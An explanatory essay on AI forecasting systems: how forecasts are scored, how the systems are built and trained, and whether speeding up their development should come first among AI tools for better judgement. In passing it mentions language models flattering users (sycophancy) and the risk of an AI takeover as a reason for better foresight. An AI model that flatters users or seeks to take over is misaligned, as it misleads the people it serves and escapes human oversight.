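# Should AI Forecasting Come First Among AI Tools for Better Judgement?

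## What is an AI forecasting system, and how is a forecast scored?

An AI forecasting system, or AI forecaster, is a program that researches a question about the future and answers with a probability or a range. Most run on one or more large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024 they have competed in public tournaments against each other and skilled people. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI want to speed up work on these systems so that governments and AI companies have good ones before they make their hardest decisions.

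Astral Codex Ten's mid-2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The AI forecaster of a company called FutureSearch was asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had launched three subagents (helper processes that each research part of the problem) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. It gave as reasons that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that fifty years of vaccine work have failed. It added that the project's timetable leaves little room for trials and approval before 2040, and that people may not keep up a regular nasal spray against a mild illness. The United States also does not routinely count colds across its population, so nobody may be able to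 show that the rate has halved. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human forecaster with a strong track record gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording.

The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it can't show that 7% is right. Waiting until 2040 wouldn't settle it either. Even if colds do halve, the forecast could still have been right, since events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. We need a record over many questions to tell whether a forecaster is good or just lucky. That requires questions whose answers everyone will accept, and a rule for scoring the probabilities against the outcomes.

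### Resolvable questions

Forecasters say a question resolves when its answer is settled. A question is resolvable when its text specifies an event, a deadline, a source that will report the outcome and a way to handle disputed cases. On Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, the usual form is "Will X happen by date Y?" The platform's guidance gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because readers could disagree about what counts as collapse. The suggested replacement is a question about the score the United States will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050.

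Most tournament questions have much nearer deadlines. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, AI forecasters had to estimate how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and how likely OpenAI was to file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces another question, which offered four options for how March would rank among the warmest on record. So a forecast can be a distribution over a number, a single probability, or a set of probabilities over several options.

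Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and still understand the question differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus therefore has two ways to void a question, neither of which produces a score. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is faulty. If a named source shuts down, the administrators look for an equivalent unless the question forbids it. For the most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group whose decision is final.

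Good criteria are hard to write. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already introduced one when the question opened, but the question's writer didn't know, so the question had to be resolved as ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, the bettors needed an arbiter because they had never defined "regularly sells" or even "restaurant".

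By this standard, the question about colds is weak. It has an event and a deadline but no source, a gap that the answer from FutureSearch's system also mentions. The wording also leaves open whether the total number of colds must halve or the number of people who catch one in a given year. An AI forecaster still returns a number for a question like this, and the number may well be useful, but it is hard to score.

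### The Brier score

The most common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between the outcome and the stated probability. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Perfect foresight earns 0 and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time earns 1. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out, someone who answers 50% to everything ends up at 0.25, so an average above that is worse than shrugging. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every number. Some older tournament results use that version.)

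The squaring removes an incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how that incentive arises under a simpler rule, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so that 80% on a true event earns 0.8. For example, if the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer is about 17%. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who gives that answer earns an average of 0.72, while one who claims 5% earns an average of 0.80.

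The Brier score does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. By her own lights, there is a chance p that she will score (1 − q)² and a chance 1 − p that she will score q². Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiply this out and the terms in pq² cancel, which leaves p − 2pq + q². That is the same as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report doesn't affect the first part, which reflects how uncertain she thinks the event is. The second part, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive for every other report, so her best policy is to report what she believes. If she believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%. On the die question, claiming 5% adds about 0.014 to her expected score.

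Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". The property matters for AI forecasters as well as people, because developers who train an AI on its scores don't want to teach it to exaggerate. But a proper rule only works this way if the forecaster is trying to get the best average score. A contest that pays only the winner gives people a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts, even if its scoring rule is proper. Metaculus divides its prize money among everyone with a positive total score, in proportion to the square of that total, and considers this essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

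### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. We can check this by counting how many forecasts near 70% came true, then doing the same at 10%, 20% and so on. Calibration is valuable in an adviser because it lets people take the probabilities at face value, but a calibrated forecaster can still know almost nothing.

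A forecaster who always quotes the base rate (the long-run frequency of that kind of event) can be perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, which is the ability to tell cases apart. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days he says 10%, and it rains on 6. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he tells wet days from dry ones much better, so his average Brier score is 0.15, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.21.

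### Head-to-head scores

A Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. A forecaster can get arbitrarily close to zero by predicting sunrises, but can't expect to beat 0.25 on fair coin flips. The lowest expected score for an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half. A fair comparison therefore has two forecasters answer the same questions at the same time.

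Metaculus applies this idea in the head-to-head score it uses to compare AI forecasters with people. It starts with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It then subtracts the second side's score from the first's and multiplies by 100. Suppose team A gives an event 80% and team B gives it 60%. If the event happens, team A's head-to-head score is about +29. If it doesn't, team A gets about −69, because it gave the true outcome only 20% while team B gave it 40%. An average score of zero over many questions means the two sides did equally well. An average of −20 on yes-or-no questions means the first side typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the second side did.

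The log score penalizes misplaced certainty far more than the Brier score does. By Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the raw log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The penalty for a wrong forecast of 100% would be infinite, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Even within these limits, one overconfident mistake can cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

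Luck is the other difficulty. If each event in a series has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected lead in Brier score of (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 per question over a rival who says 60%. On any single question, though, she gains 0.07 on her rival if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. Her expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. The human and AI teams in the spring 2026 tournament shared 99 questions. The AI team averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was better. A season of that size can reveal a large gap in skill but can't reliably rank teams that are close.

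### Superforecasters and Pro forecasters

Comparing machines with the best human forecasters also requires a way to find those people. The standard method comes from a tournament on geopolitical questions that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. The team trained volunteers to avoid common biases, had them argue in teams and trade in prediction markets, and tuned the algorithms that combined everyone's forecasts. It also grouped the top performers into elite teams of "super forecasters". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these were the top 2% from the first year, and their teams then beat every other group.

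*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the leading forecasters from the first year kept their accuracy two years running, over hundreds of questions on many subjects. This is good evidence that forecasting skill is real and lasts, because a first-year ranking is partly luck and one would have expected the leaders to slide back towards the average in the second year. It is less clear how much of the skill belongs to the individuals, because selection also placed them among unusually able teammates who shared news and questioned each other's reasoning.

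Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the method for identifying superforecasters as posing 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, then picking the top 2% of forecasters. The label can suggest more than this method shows, because every group has a top 2%, as the blog Slate Star Codex remarked. Nothing in the data points to a sharp break between superforecasters and the people just below them.

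"Superforecaster" is also a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's Warren Hatch objects to using the word for anyone who forecasts well. The company only considers candidates who have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. Hatch argues that the value comes from combining the forecasts of a diverse, trained team.

AI forecasters in Metaculus's tournaments compete against a different group, the platform's paid Pro forecasters, who also do commissioned work such as respiratory disease forecasts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An older profile by the Federation of American Scientists, *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, put the entry bar at the top 2% of users. In July 2026 Metaculus described a much stricter selection. Every Pro had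 forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, the median Pro on more than 900, and by the platform's own estimate all had ranked in its top 0.1%. Pros may well be as good as Good Judgment's forecasters, but a tie between an AI forecaster and the Pros is only indirect evidence of how the AI compares with Superforecasters in the trademarked sense.

### Epistemic tools and deliberate acceleration

AI forecasters are epistemic tools, which help people form true and well-supported beliefs. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, groups them with systems that check facts and systems that help people think through philosophical questions. Deliberate acceleration means spending money, talent or computing power to make a chosen application arrive earlier. For forecasting, that could mean collecting good questions,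 building tests, improving the software that steers a language model through its research (its scaffolding), or persuading whoever controls large amounts of computing power to devote some of it to forecasting. Some obstacles have little to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or an agency that has no reason to trust the forecasts.

A more capable general model makes for better forecasters, but it also improves most other uses of such models, including dangerous ones, so forecasting gains no head start. A large set of well-written questions, or an interface that suits a ministry's analysts, helps forecasting and does little elsewhere. Forethought is interested in this second kind of work, which is specific to one application, because it could make a protective capability available before the danger it is supposed to help with. The two kinds of work can overlap. Forecasting draws on planning,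 causal reasoning and an understanding of human motives, so a training method that improved those skills might also improve other uses of the same model.

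## Why put forecasting first among AI tools for better judgement?

Money and talent spent on AI forecasters could go into fact-checkers, argument mappers or negotiation aids instead. Several authors give reasons to favour forecasters. Put together, their reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Better foresight would prevent serious mistakes about advanced AI.
2. Forecasts have scores, so developers can measure progress and a good system can earn trust.
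3. Forecasts bear directly on AI timelines (how soon AI will reach a given level of ability) and on AI policy.
4. Effort now changes when good systems arrive or who has them.

Even if all four are true, forecasting might not deserve to come first, because another tool might prevent more mistakes for the same effort.

### What it takes for the premises to hold

Lukas Finnveden makes the boldest claim about foresight. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the danger. His probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. In *Project idea*, Todd (2024) gives the example of judging how likely it is that a particular system isn't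 aligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended.

Better forecasts can help this much only if the mistakes come from false beliefs, and some dangerous decisions don't. A company may know that its next model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and release it anyway, because it expects a less careful rival to release something similar.

Shared forecasts might do a little more. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's 2025 case for these tools, hope that AI systems with strong track records could "align expectations between parties". If two governments disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will arrive, a forecaster that both trust could remove one obstacle to a deal. But a government can believe the forecast and still cheat on the deal, which is presumably why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list negotiation tools and treaty verification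 as a separate group.

Scores are useful to both developers and users. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that metrics tend to speed up development. They do so mainly because an AI can learn from them automatically, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself, but they also give developers a target. Scores also give users evidence of how reliable a system is, since a minister who can't follow its reasoning can still see how often its 80% forecasts come true.

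This only helps the minister if the questions in the record resemble the one she faces. She may also want to know the reasoning behind a forecast. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, in which the grant-maker invited bids to build AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, warns that accuracy alone often fails to convince decision-makers. It therefore also sought tools that explain that reasoning.

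In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden had already argued for starting early. Reputations take a long time to build, and in many controversies nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour. Opposing camps might therefore agree now to give such a method some weight. Once its answers are known, the losing side will have a reason to deny that it works. Forecasters are well placed to act before then, since they can build a track record on uncontroversial questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver.

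Forecasts about timelines and policy are only useful if someone would choose differently depending on the answer. Coefficient Giving uses the example of a candidate whose chance of winning moves from 45% to 60%. The election may be very important, but most people have nothing clear to do in response to the change. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, are often more useful. A company about to release a model would want to know the chance of serious harm if it releases the model now and the chance if it tests it for six more months first.

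Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people might bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by a few weeks or months, and could bring forward those the market rewards less by many months or even years. They find it hard to imagine speeding up any key application by decades, but argue that even small gains could matter because AI is changing so fast. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that developers could already build several very useful tools but haven't.

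Effort could also affect who gets good forecasts. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) warns that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest actors could use their superior foresight to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that they can check each other. Work on access could therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the first good system arrive sooner.

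### Understanding the world and building technology

Finnveden's interest in forecasting is part of a broader preference for AI to become good at understanding the world faster than it becomes good at building technology. His examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and his examples of building are coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. New technologies could cause accidents, above all an AI takeover, or help the wrong people make biological weapons, and better understanding could reduce those risks. Finnveden suspects that it's good for understanding to improve faster, but says he isn't confident.

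This preference only matters in practice if people can speed up one without speeding up the other just as much. Finnveden thinks they may be able to, because the two kinds of work differ in four ways:

- People who build technology usually get better feedback, since a program runs or crashes.
- They can more often use precise mathematical models.
- Their problems are more specialised and split more easily into parts. Someone assessing an AI treaty has to combine messy evidence from engineering, economics and diplomacy.
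- Their work is usually less political, so they have less bias to correct for.

He grants that all four have exceptions. He still thinks they hold often enough for different methods to suit the two kinds of work, which would give people a way to advance understanding in particular.

The difference in feedback also suggests why AI might, by default, get better at building technology faster than it gets better at forecasting the consequences. Developers can most easily train AI to do what they can measure. As Finnveden observes, it's easier to measure whether you have developed a powerful technology than whether you have correctly forecast that its release would probably cause an irreversible catastrophe.

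Forecasting is a kind of understanding, but on short-range questions it gets good feedback, more like engineering does. That makes it a convenient place to start, but it may also mean that forecasting needs less help than any other part of understanding. If the worry is that AI will lag wherever feedback is poor, philosophy and strategy seem to deserve scarce effort more than forecasting does.

Finnveden also supports work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when nobody can directly reward it for honesty. He imagines an AI that learns to predict the stock market. It could develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only a list of prices, and a good forecasting score wouldn't reveal those methods or hypotheses.

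### Feedback from the world and from people

The case for putting forecasting first depends heavily on the claim that its feedback is unusually good. The table compares the most readily available source of feedback for five epistemic and coordination tools.

| Tool | Readiest feedback | What the feedback can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecaster | What happened by the deadline | Whether the question was worth asking |
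| Fact-checker | Agreement with verdicts that people already accept | Errors in those verdicts |
| Literature-review assistant | Overlap with the studies in an expert's review | Whether the review's conclusion is true |
| Argument mapper | Readers' ratings of the map | Whether those readers now judge better |
| Negotiation aid | Each party's yes or no to a deal | Whether the deal will last, or a better one existed |

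The negotiation aid in the table follows a design that Vaintrob sketched on Forethought's podcast. Each party has an AI delegate that has information about its preferences. The delegates try out a huge number of proposals with each other, then report the results to the people they represent. Those people's agreement counts for more than a rating because it is part of the tool's purpose, but it can't show whether they understood what they agreed to.

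An AI forecaster that learns from outcomes can become more accurate than human experts, while one that learns only from their ratings will struggle to. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, but every expert puts the chance at 20%. The experts will give an AI forecast of 70% a low rating, and training on those ratings will teach the AI to say 20%. Training on outcomes will instead push it towards 70%. Over many such questions, a forecast of 70% earns an average Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the experts (lower is better).

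People also reward things other than accuracy. Coefficient Giving worries about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them. Mild sycophancy often makes users more satisfied, so companies have a commercial reason to tolerate it. Finnveden similarly argues that it's easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. A literature-review assistant can raise its ratings by telling a researcher that the evidence supports her theory. But a forecast of Tesla's deliveries is scored against the number of cars Tesla delivers, which flattery can't change.

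Forecasting still requires human judgement, because someone has to write the questions and decide how they resolve. Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. But people can agree on the resolution criteria before they know which forecast those criteria will favour. That is harder to do when a reader rates a finished argument map.

Developers of other tools can get some of this advantage. Vaintrob suggests a benchmark for how much better informed people are after they use an AI tool, and Coefficient Giving invited proposals for similar experiments. For example, a fact-checker's developers could ask readers about claims whose truth is already well established, then see whether the tool improves their answers. But it is hard to find enough questions with known answers that the AI hasn't already seen. Forecasting has a steady supply because events resolve open questions every day.

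*Design sketches* describes automated scenario planning, which is closely related to forecasting. An AI repeatedly simulates how events might unfold after a decision. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. *Design sketches* concludes that the route to better scenario planning is less clear than the route to better forecasting, because the feedback is slower and noisier.

### How strongly the authors recommend it

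Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and Gooen all recommend work on AI forecasting, but none of them ranks it above every rival.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give AI forecasting systems as one example of what to build and datasets for automating alignment research as another. Their most ambitious recommendation is that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on accelerating helpful AI applications of some kind, not specifically forecasting. When the podcast's host asked Vaintrob for a concrete epistemic tool, she suggested forecasting but added that she hadn't followed the work on it closely. She also said that better prioritisation among the applications was one of the things she most wanted.

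Finnveden asks more specifically for better forecasting benchmarks, and for AI systems that write forecasting questions and later look up the answers. Such systems could produce far more training data than people can. They also fit his advice to choose projects that benefit from growing computing power, since he expects much other work on epistemic tools to be obsolete within a couple of years. But he lists these ideas in "no particular order", alongside eliciting latent knowledge and experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth. In *Project ideas*, his two favourites were legislation against harmful AI persuasion and an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions.

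Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argues that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes, and that organisations with better judgement would probably coordinate better, which might mean fewer wars. He expects AI forecasts to become part of everyday software, for instance to estimate project budgets or handle unusual insurance claims. He also thinks AI forecasters will be easier to study than human ones, because researchers can run the same system hundreds of times and change one part at a time.

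Gooen calls his notes a rough brainstorm and doesn't try to put the possible projects in order. He thinks such projects are most likely to fail by having no impact. He isn't very worried about active harm, because developers could use their own tools to judge whether further progress would do more harm than good, and stop if it would. That safeguard seems weak, because it depends on developers asking the question, trusting an unwelcome answer and giving up whatever they stood to gain.

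The closest thing to a ranking comes from Coefficient Giving, which planned to give about $8–10 million to AI for forecasting and to a broader category that included fact-checkers and argument analysers. It was "more confident about our vision" for forecasting and expected to fund more projects there, but said it might well reverse this view. Its greater confidence also doesn't show that it thought forecasting would do the most good, and the comparison left out most of the other AI tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend.

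Coefficient Giving has since closed its Forecasting Fund, which became inactive on 30 March 2026. This isn't a reversal, because the organisation still makes key forecasting grants through other funds. These endorsements are also not independent of each other, since Finnveden gave substantial input to the request for proposals, whose acknowledgements thank Gooen and Cotton-Barratt.

### Easy to score, but how useful?

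Forecasts are much easier to check than many other judgements, and good scoring lets developers see that their forecasters are improving. But an organization with good forecasts can still make serious mistakes, and the scores don't show whether better forecasting would prevent more of them than a better fact-checker or negotiation aid would.

The easiest questions to score may often not be the most valuable. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) compares AI forecasting with deciding whether to start a company. A would-be founder can estimate what she would earn from the company and from staying in her job, and use the estimates to guide her choice. People have mostly asked forecasting questions about AI to get a general picture of the field instead. For example, one of the first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress was how many natural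 language processing papers would appear in an online archive.

More useful questions tend to be harder. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* argues that they require something closer to a research project than the few hours of work behind most public forecasts. *Design sketches* concedes that base rates help least with some of the most important questions. So an AI forecaster could climb the rankings for years without getting much better at the questions people want it for.

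*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* takes the objection further. In theory, someone could be perfectly calibrated about everything to do with AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and do nothing to make it safer. The essay is about human forecasters, but the point also applies to AI ones. The essay accepts that forecasts can help researchers choose between alignment strategies, but questions how much that choice depends on when AGI will arrive.

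Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's point about metrics can also count against putting forecasting first. If a good metric speeds up development, the tools that lack one may have the most to gain from extra effort. The two writers suggest that people who want better negotiation tools might invest in benchmarks for them. Forecasting already has several public tests, and Coefficient Giving told applicants they would need a strong case for adding another test of accuracy.

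Defenders of forecasting can answer that it would help to test the other tools. Researchers could give one group of people an argument mapper, leave a second group without it, and ask both to forecast the same events. If the first group gets better Brier scores, the mapper has probably improved their judgement. This test only measures help with prediction, so it would miss a tool that clarified a moral question or produced a fairer deal, but it is still better than asking people whether they liked the mapper. However, the test needs only a large supply of good questions and a way to resolve them, so it is a stronger reason to build those early than to build the AI forecasters.

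## How do resolved questions make AI forecasters better?

In backtesting, developers ask an AI forecaster to answer a resolved question as though the outcome were still unknown, then score the answer immediately. With enough resolved questions, they can test changes to the forecaster's software, correct its recurring errors and train the language model inside it. However, the outcome may be in the model's training data or turn up in the forecaster's searches, which would make the score less reliable.

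### From a question to a probability

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 14 language models to estimate probabilities without looking anything up. Most did about as well as someone who always says 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208 (lower is better), while the combined human forecasts on the platforms that supplied the questions scored 0.149. The researchers then built a system that searched the news, reasoned in a set order and combined several forecasts. It scored 0.179.

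Many current systems have kept this basic design, including one from the company Cassi. Cassi led the AI systems on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test of AI forecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how Cassi's system works. A question from Halawi's dataset can illustrate the steps: would SpaceX's Starship rocket lift off before 1 May 2023? A frozen valve had stopped an attempt on 17 April.

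1. **Split the question.** A language model writes sub-questions and search queries. Here it might ask how long the repair will take and whether the launch licence is still valid. Halawi and colleagues added this step because searching for the main question alone missed too much. For an election, it found polls but not campaign finances.
2. **Search and filter.** Cassi's system searches the web and keeps the results that are relevant and recent. Some newer forecasters search repeatedly, so that what they learn from one page can suggest the next query.
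3. **Forecast several times.** Cassi used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. Halawi's instructions told the model to argue both sides, weigh the arguments, give a first estimate, and then check it against base rates. For Starship, a useful base rate would be how often rockets launch within two weeks of a minor fault.
4. **Combine the forecasts.** In Cassi's system, another language model reads the reasoning and produces one forecast. Halawi's took a trimmed mean of six forecasts, an average that discounts the extremes.
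5. **Adjust the result.** If a question comes from a prediction platform and Cassi's forecast is far from the market price, a language model gets a chance to reconsider.

Starship lifted off on 20 April.

Halawi and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. Without a model trained for forecasting, the Brier score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186. When they removed the news search as well, it worsened to 0.206, almost the same as the best model's score without the system. So most of the improvement came from up-to-date information, and the instructions for reasoning added little by themselves.

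Combining forecasts helps because separate attempts make partly different mistakes. Suppose two attempts give 50% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, but a combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.04 better. The improvement would also be 0.04 if the event didn't happen. If both attempts give the same wrong answer, averaging them doesn't help.

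Developers disagree about how elaborate this step should be. xAI gave its Grok model search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. Bastani and colleagues report that this tied with Cassi's much more complicated system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several agents research the question separately and a supervisor investigates their disagreements. In the version that *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested, ten agents ran up to six searches each, and the supervisor replaced their average forecast only when highly confident.

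Cassi's adjustment towards the market improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, but some of that accuracy came from the people who set the price. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing an AI with a human crowd becomes circular if the AI can copy the crowd. A system that relies on market prices will also lose that benefit on questions nobody is trading, which include most questions a ministry or company would want to ask privately.

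### Correcting the probabilities

A forecaster may be consistently too timid or too bold. Platt scaling corrects this by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its past forecasts and their outcomes. If the original forecast is p, the corrected forecast q is given by

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p)).

The constants a and b are the values that best fit the record. The curve pushes forecasts away from 50% if b is above 1 and pulls them towards 50% if b is below 1. The constant a moves every forecast up or down, which helps if the forecaster tends to give "yes" too high a probability.

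Suppose an underconfident forecaster's record gives a = 0 and b = 1.5. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power of 1.5 gives 8, so the corrected odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%. A forecast of 20% becomes 11%, and 50% stays the same. If the events this forecaster puts at 80% happen 89% of the time, the correction improves the expected Brier score on those events from 0.107 to 0.099.

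Metaculus applied Platt scaling to AI forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments and measured an average improvement of 0.016 Brier points on binary (yes-or-no) questions. The Brier score squares errors, so this is equivalent to removing an error of about 13 percentage points from every forecast. On multiple-choice questions the improvement was only 0.005.

Some systems don't need the correction. Halawi's system was already well calibrated, and standard recalibration methods didn't improve it. Cassi skips the step on the grounds that current language models are broadly well calibrated. A badly chosen curve can also make forecasts worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits separate curves to questions from different sources, because a single curve can pull extreme forecasts toward the middle when they were already right.

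Platt scaling also can't improve a forecaster's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If the forecaster rated a coup in one country as more likely than a coup in another, it will still do so after the correction.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can improve that ability by training the model itself. Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 to imitate successful forecasts. They generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning with forecasts, selected 13,253 that had beaten the human crowd, and trained the model on 6,000 of them. Selecting forecasts by their results favours bold ones that were right by luck. To limit this, the researchers discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's.

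Newer projects use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on questions and its score serves as a reward:

1. The model receives a question, usually with information that was available on some past date.
2. It reasons through the question several times, and each attempt ends in a probability.
3. A program scores each probability against the outcome.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that reasoning like that behind the better forecasts becomes more likely, and reasoning like that behind the worse ones becomes less likely.

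Suppose a model forecasts the same question four times, giving 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, where lower is better, and they average 0.235. Training reinforces the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts because they beat that average. A forecast of 99% would have earned an even bigger reward on this question, even if its reasoning was bad. Honest probabilities still earn the best average reward in the long run, but the model needs many questions to learn this because each outcome is partly luck.

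Training can also go wrong for technical reasons. A common algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their spread, which exaggerates tiny differences when attempts nearly agree. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dropping this step, limiting the length of answers and filtering out gibberish kept training stable over more than 100,000 events.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will X happen before date Y?" Mantic's research agents gathered the background for each question in advance. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each one a weight. The weighted scenarios together gave the probability that the event would happen before any given deadline.

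Mantic tested the model on questions from Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, using a logarithmic score on which always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. The probability it typically gave the actual outcome rose from about 65% to about 69%. A version without Mantic's research and scenario tools gained only 3 points from training.

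The trained model was also useful because its errors differed from the other models' errors. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The gain may be overstated. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which covers the test period and the months after it. Mantic kept the test questions out of training, but learning how later events turned out may still have taught the model something about what happened during the test period. The general models in the comparison did not have this advantage.

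Training has also let small models match or beat larger ones. Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it hadn't trained on, while Qwen3-235B, a general model with about seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions from the daily news, forecast as well as gpt-oss-120b, which hadn't had this training. OpenForecaster also made fewer false statements on a test of factual knowledge, which suggests that the training taught it something about the limits of its knowledge.

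Newer projects apply the method to specialised subjects or make it easier to copy. Lightning Rod claims in *From Metric to Prediction Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* that its trained version of gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-5 at forecasting supply chain disruptions. It reports that 35% of its model's high-risk warnings were right, compared with 9% of GPT-5's. The company also says the model started using base rates without being told to. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* provides code for training a model on resolved prediction markets, with the data split by date.

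Training doesn't always help. *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* reports that a specially trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 3.23 points on 35 live tournament questions, while the ordinary o4-mini, in a simpler system, averaged 4.16. That is too few questions to show that training made the model worse, but a developer who had only run backtests might have expected a clear improvement.

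### Writing questions in bulk

People can't easily write the tens of thousands of questions that this training uses. One solution is to fill in templates from public data. ForecastBench does this with share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia, among other sources, and can resolve the questions by checking the same sources later. This works well for anything already published as a series of numbers.

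For other subjects, language models can turn source material into questions, check the wording, and research the answers after the deadline, but most drafts are rejected. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) turned 2,500 seeds, the raw material for questions, into 14,073 questions. Only 1,793 passed the automatic checks, and 1,499 were kept.

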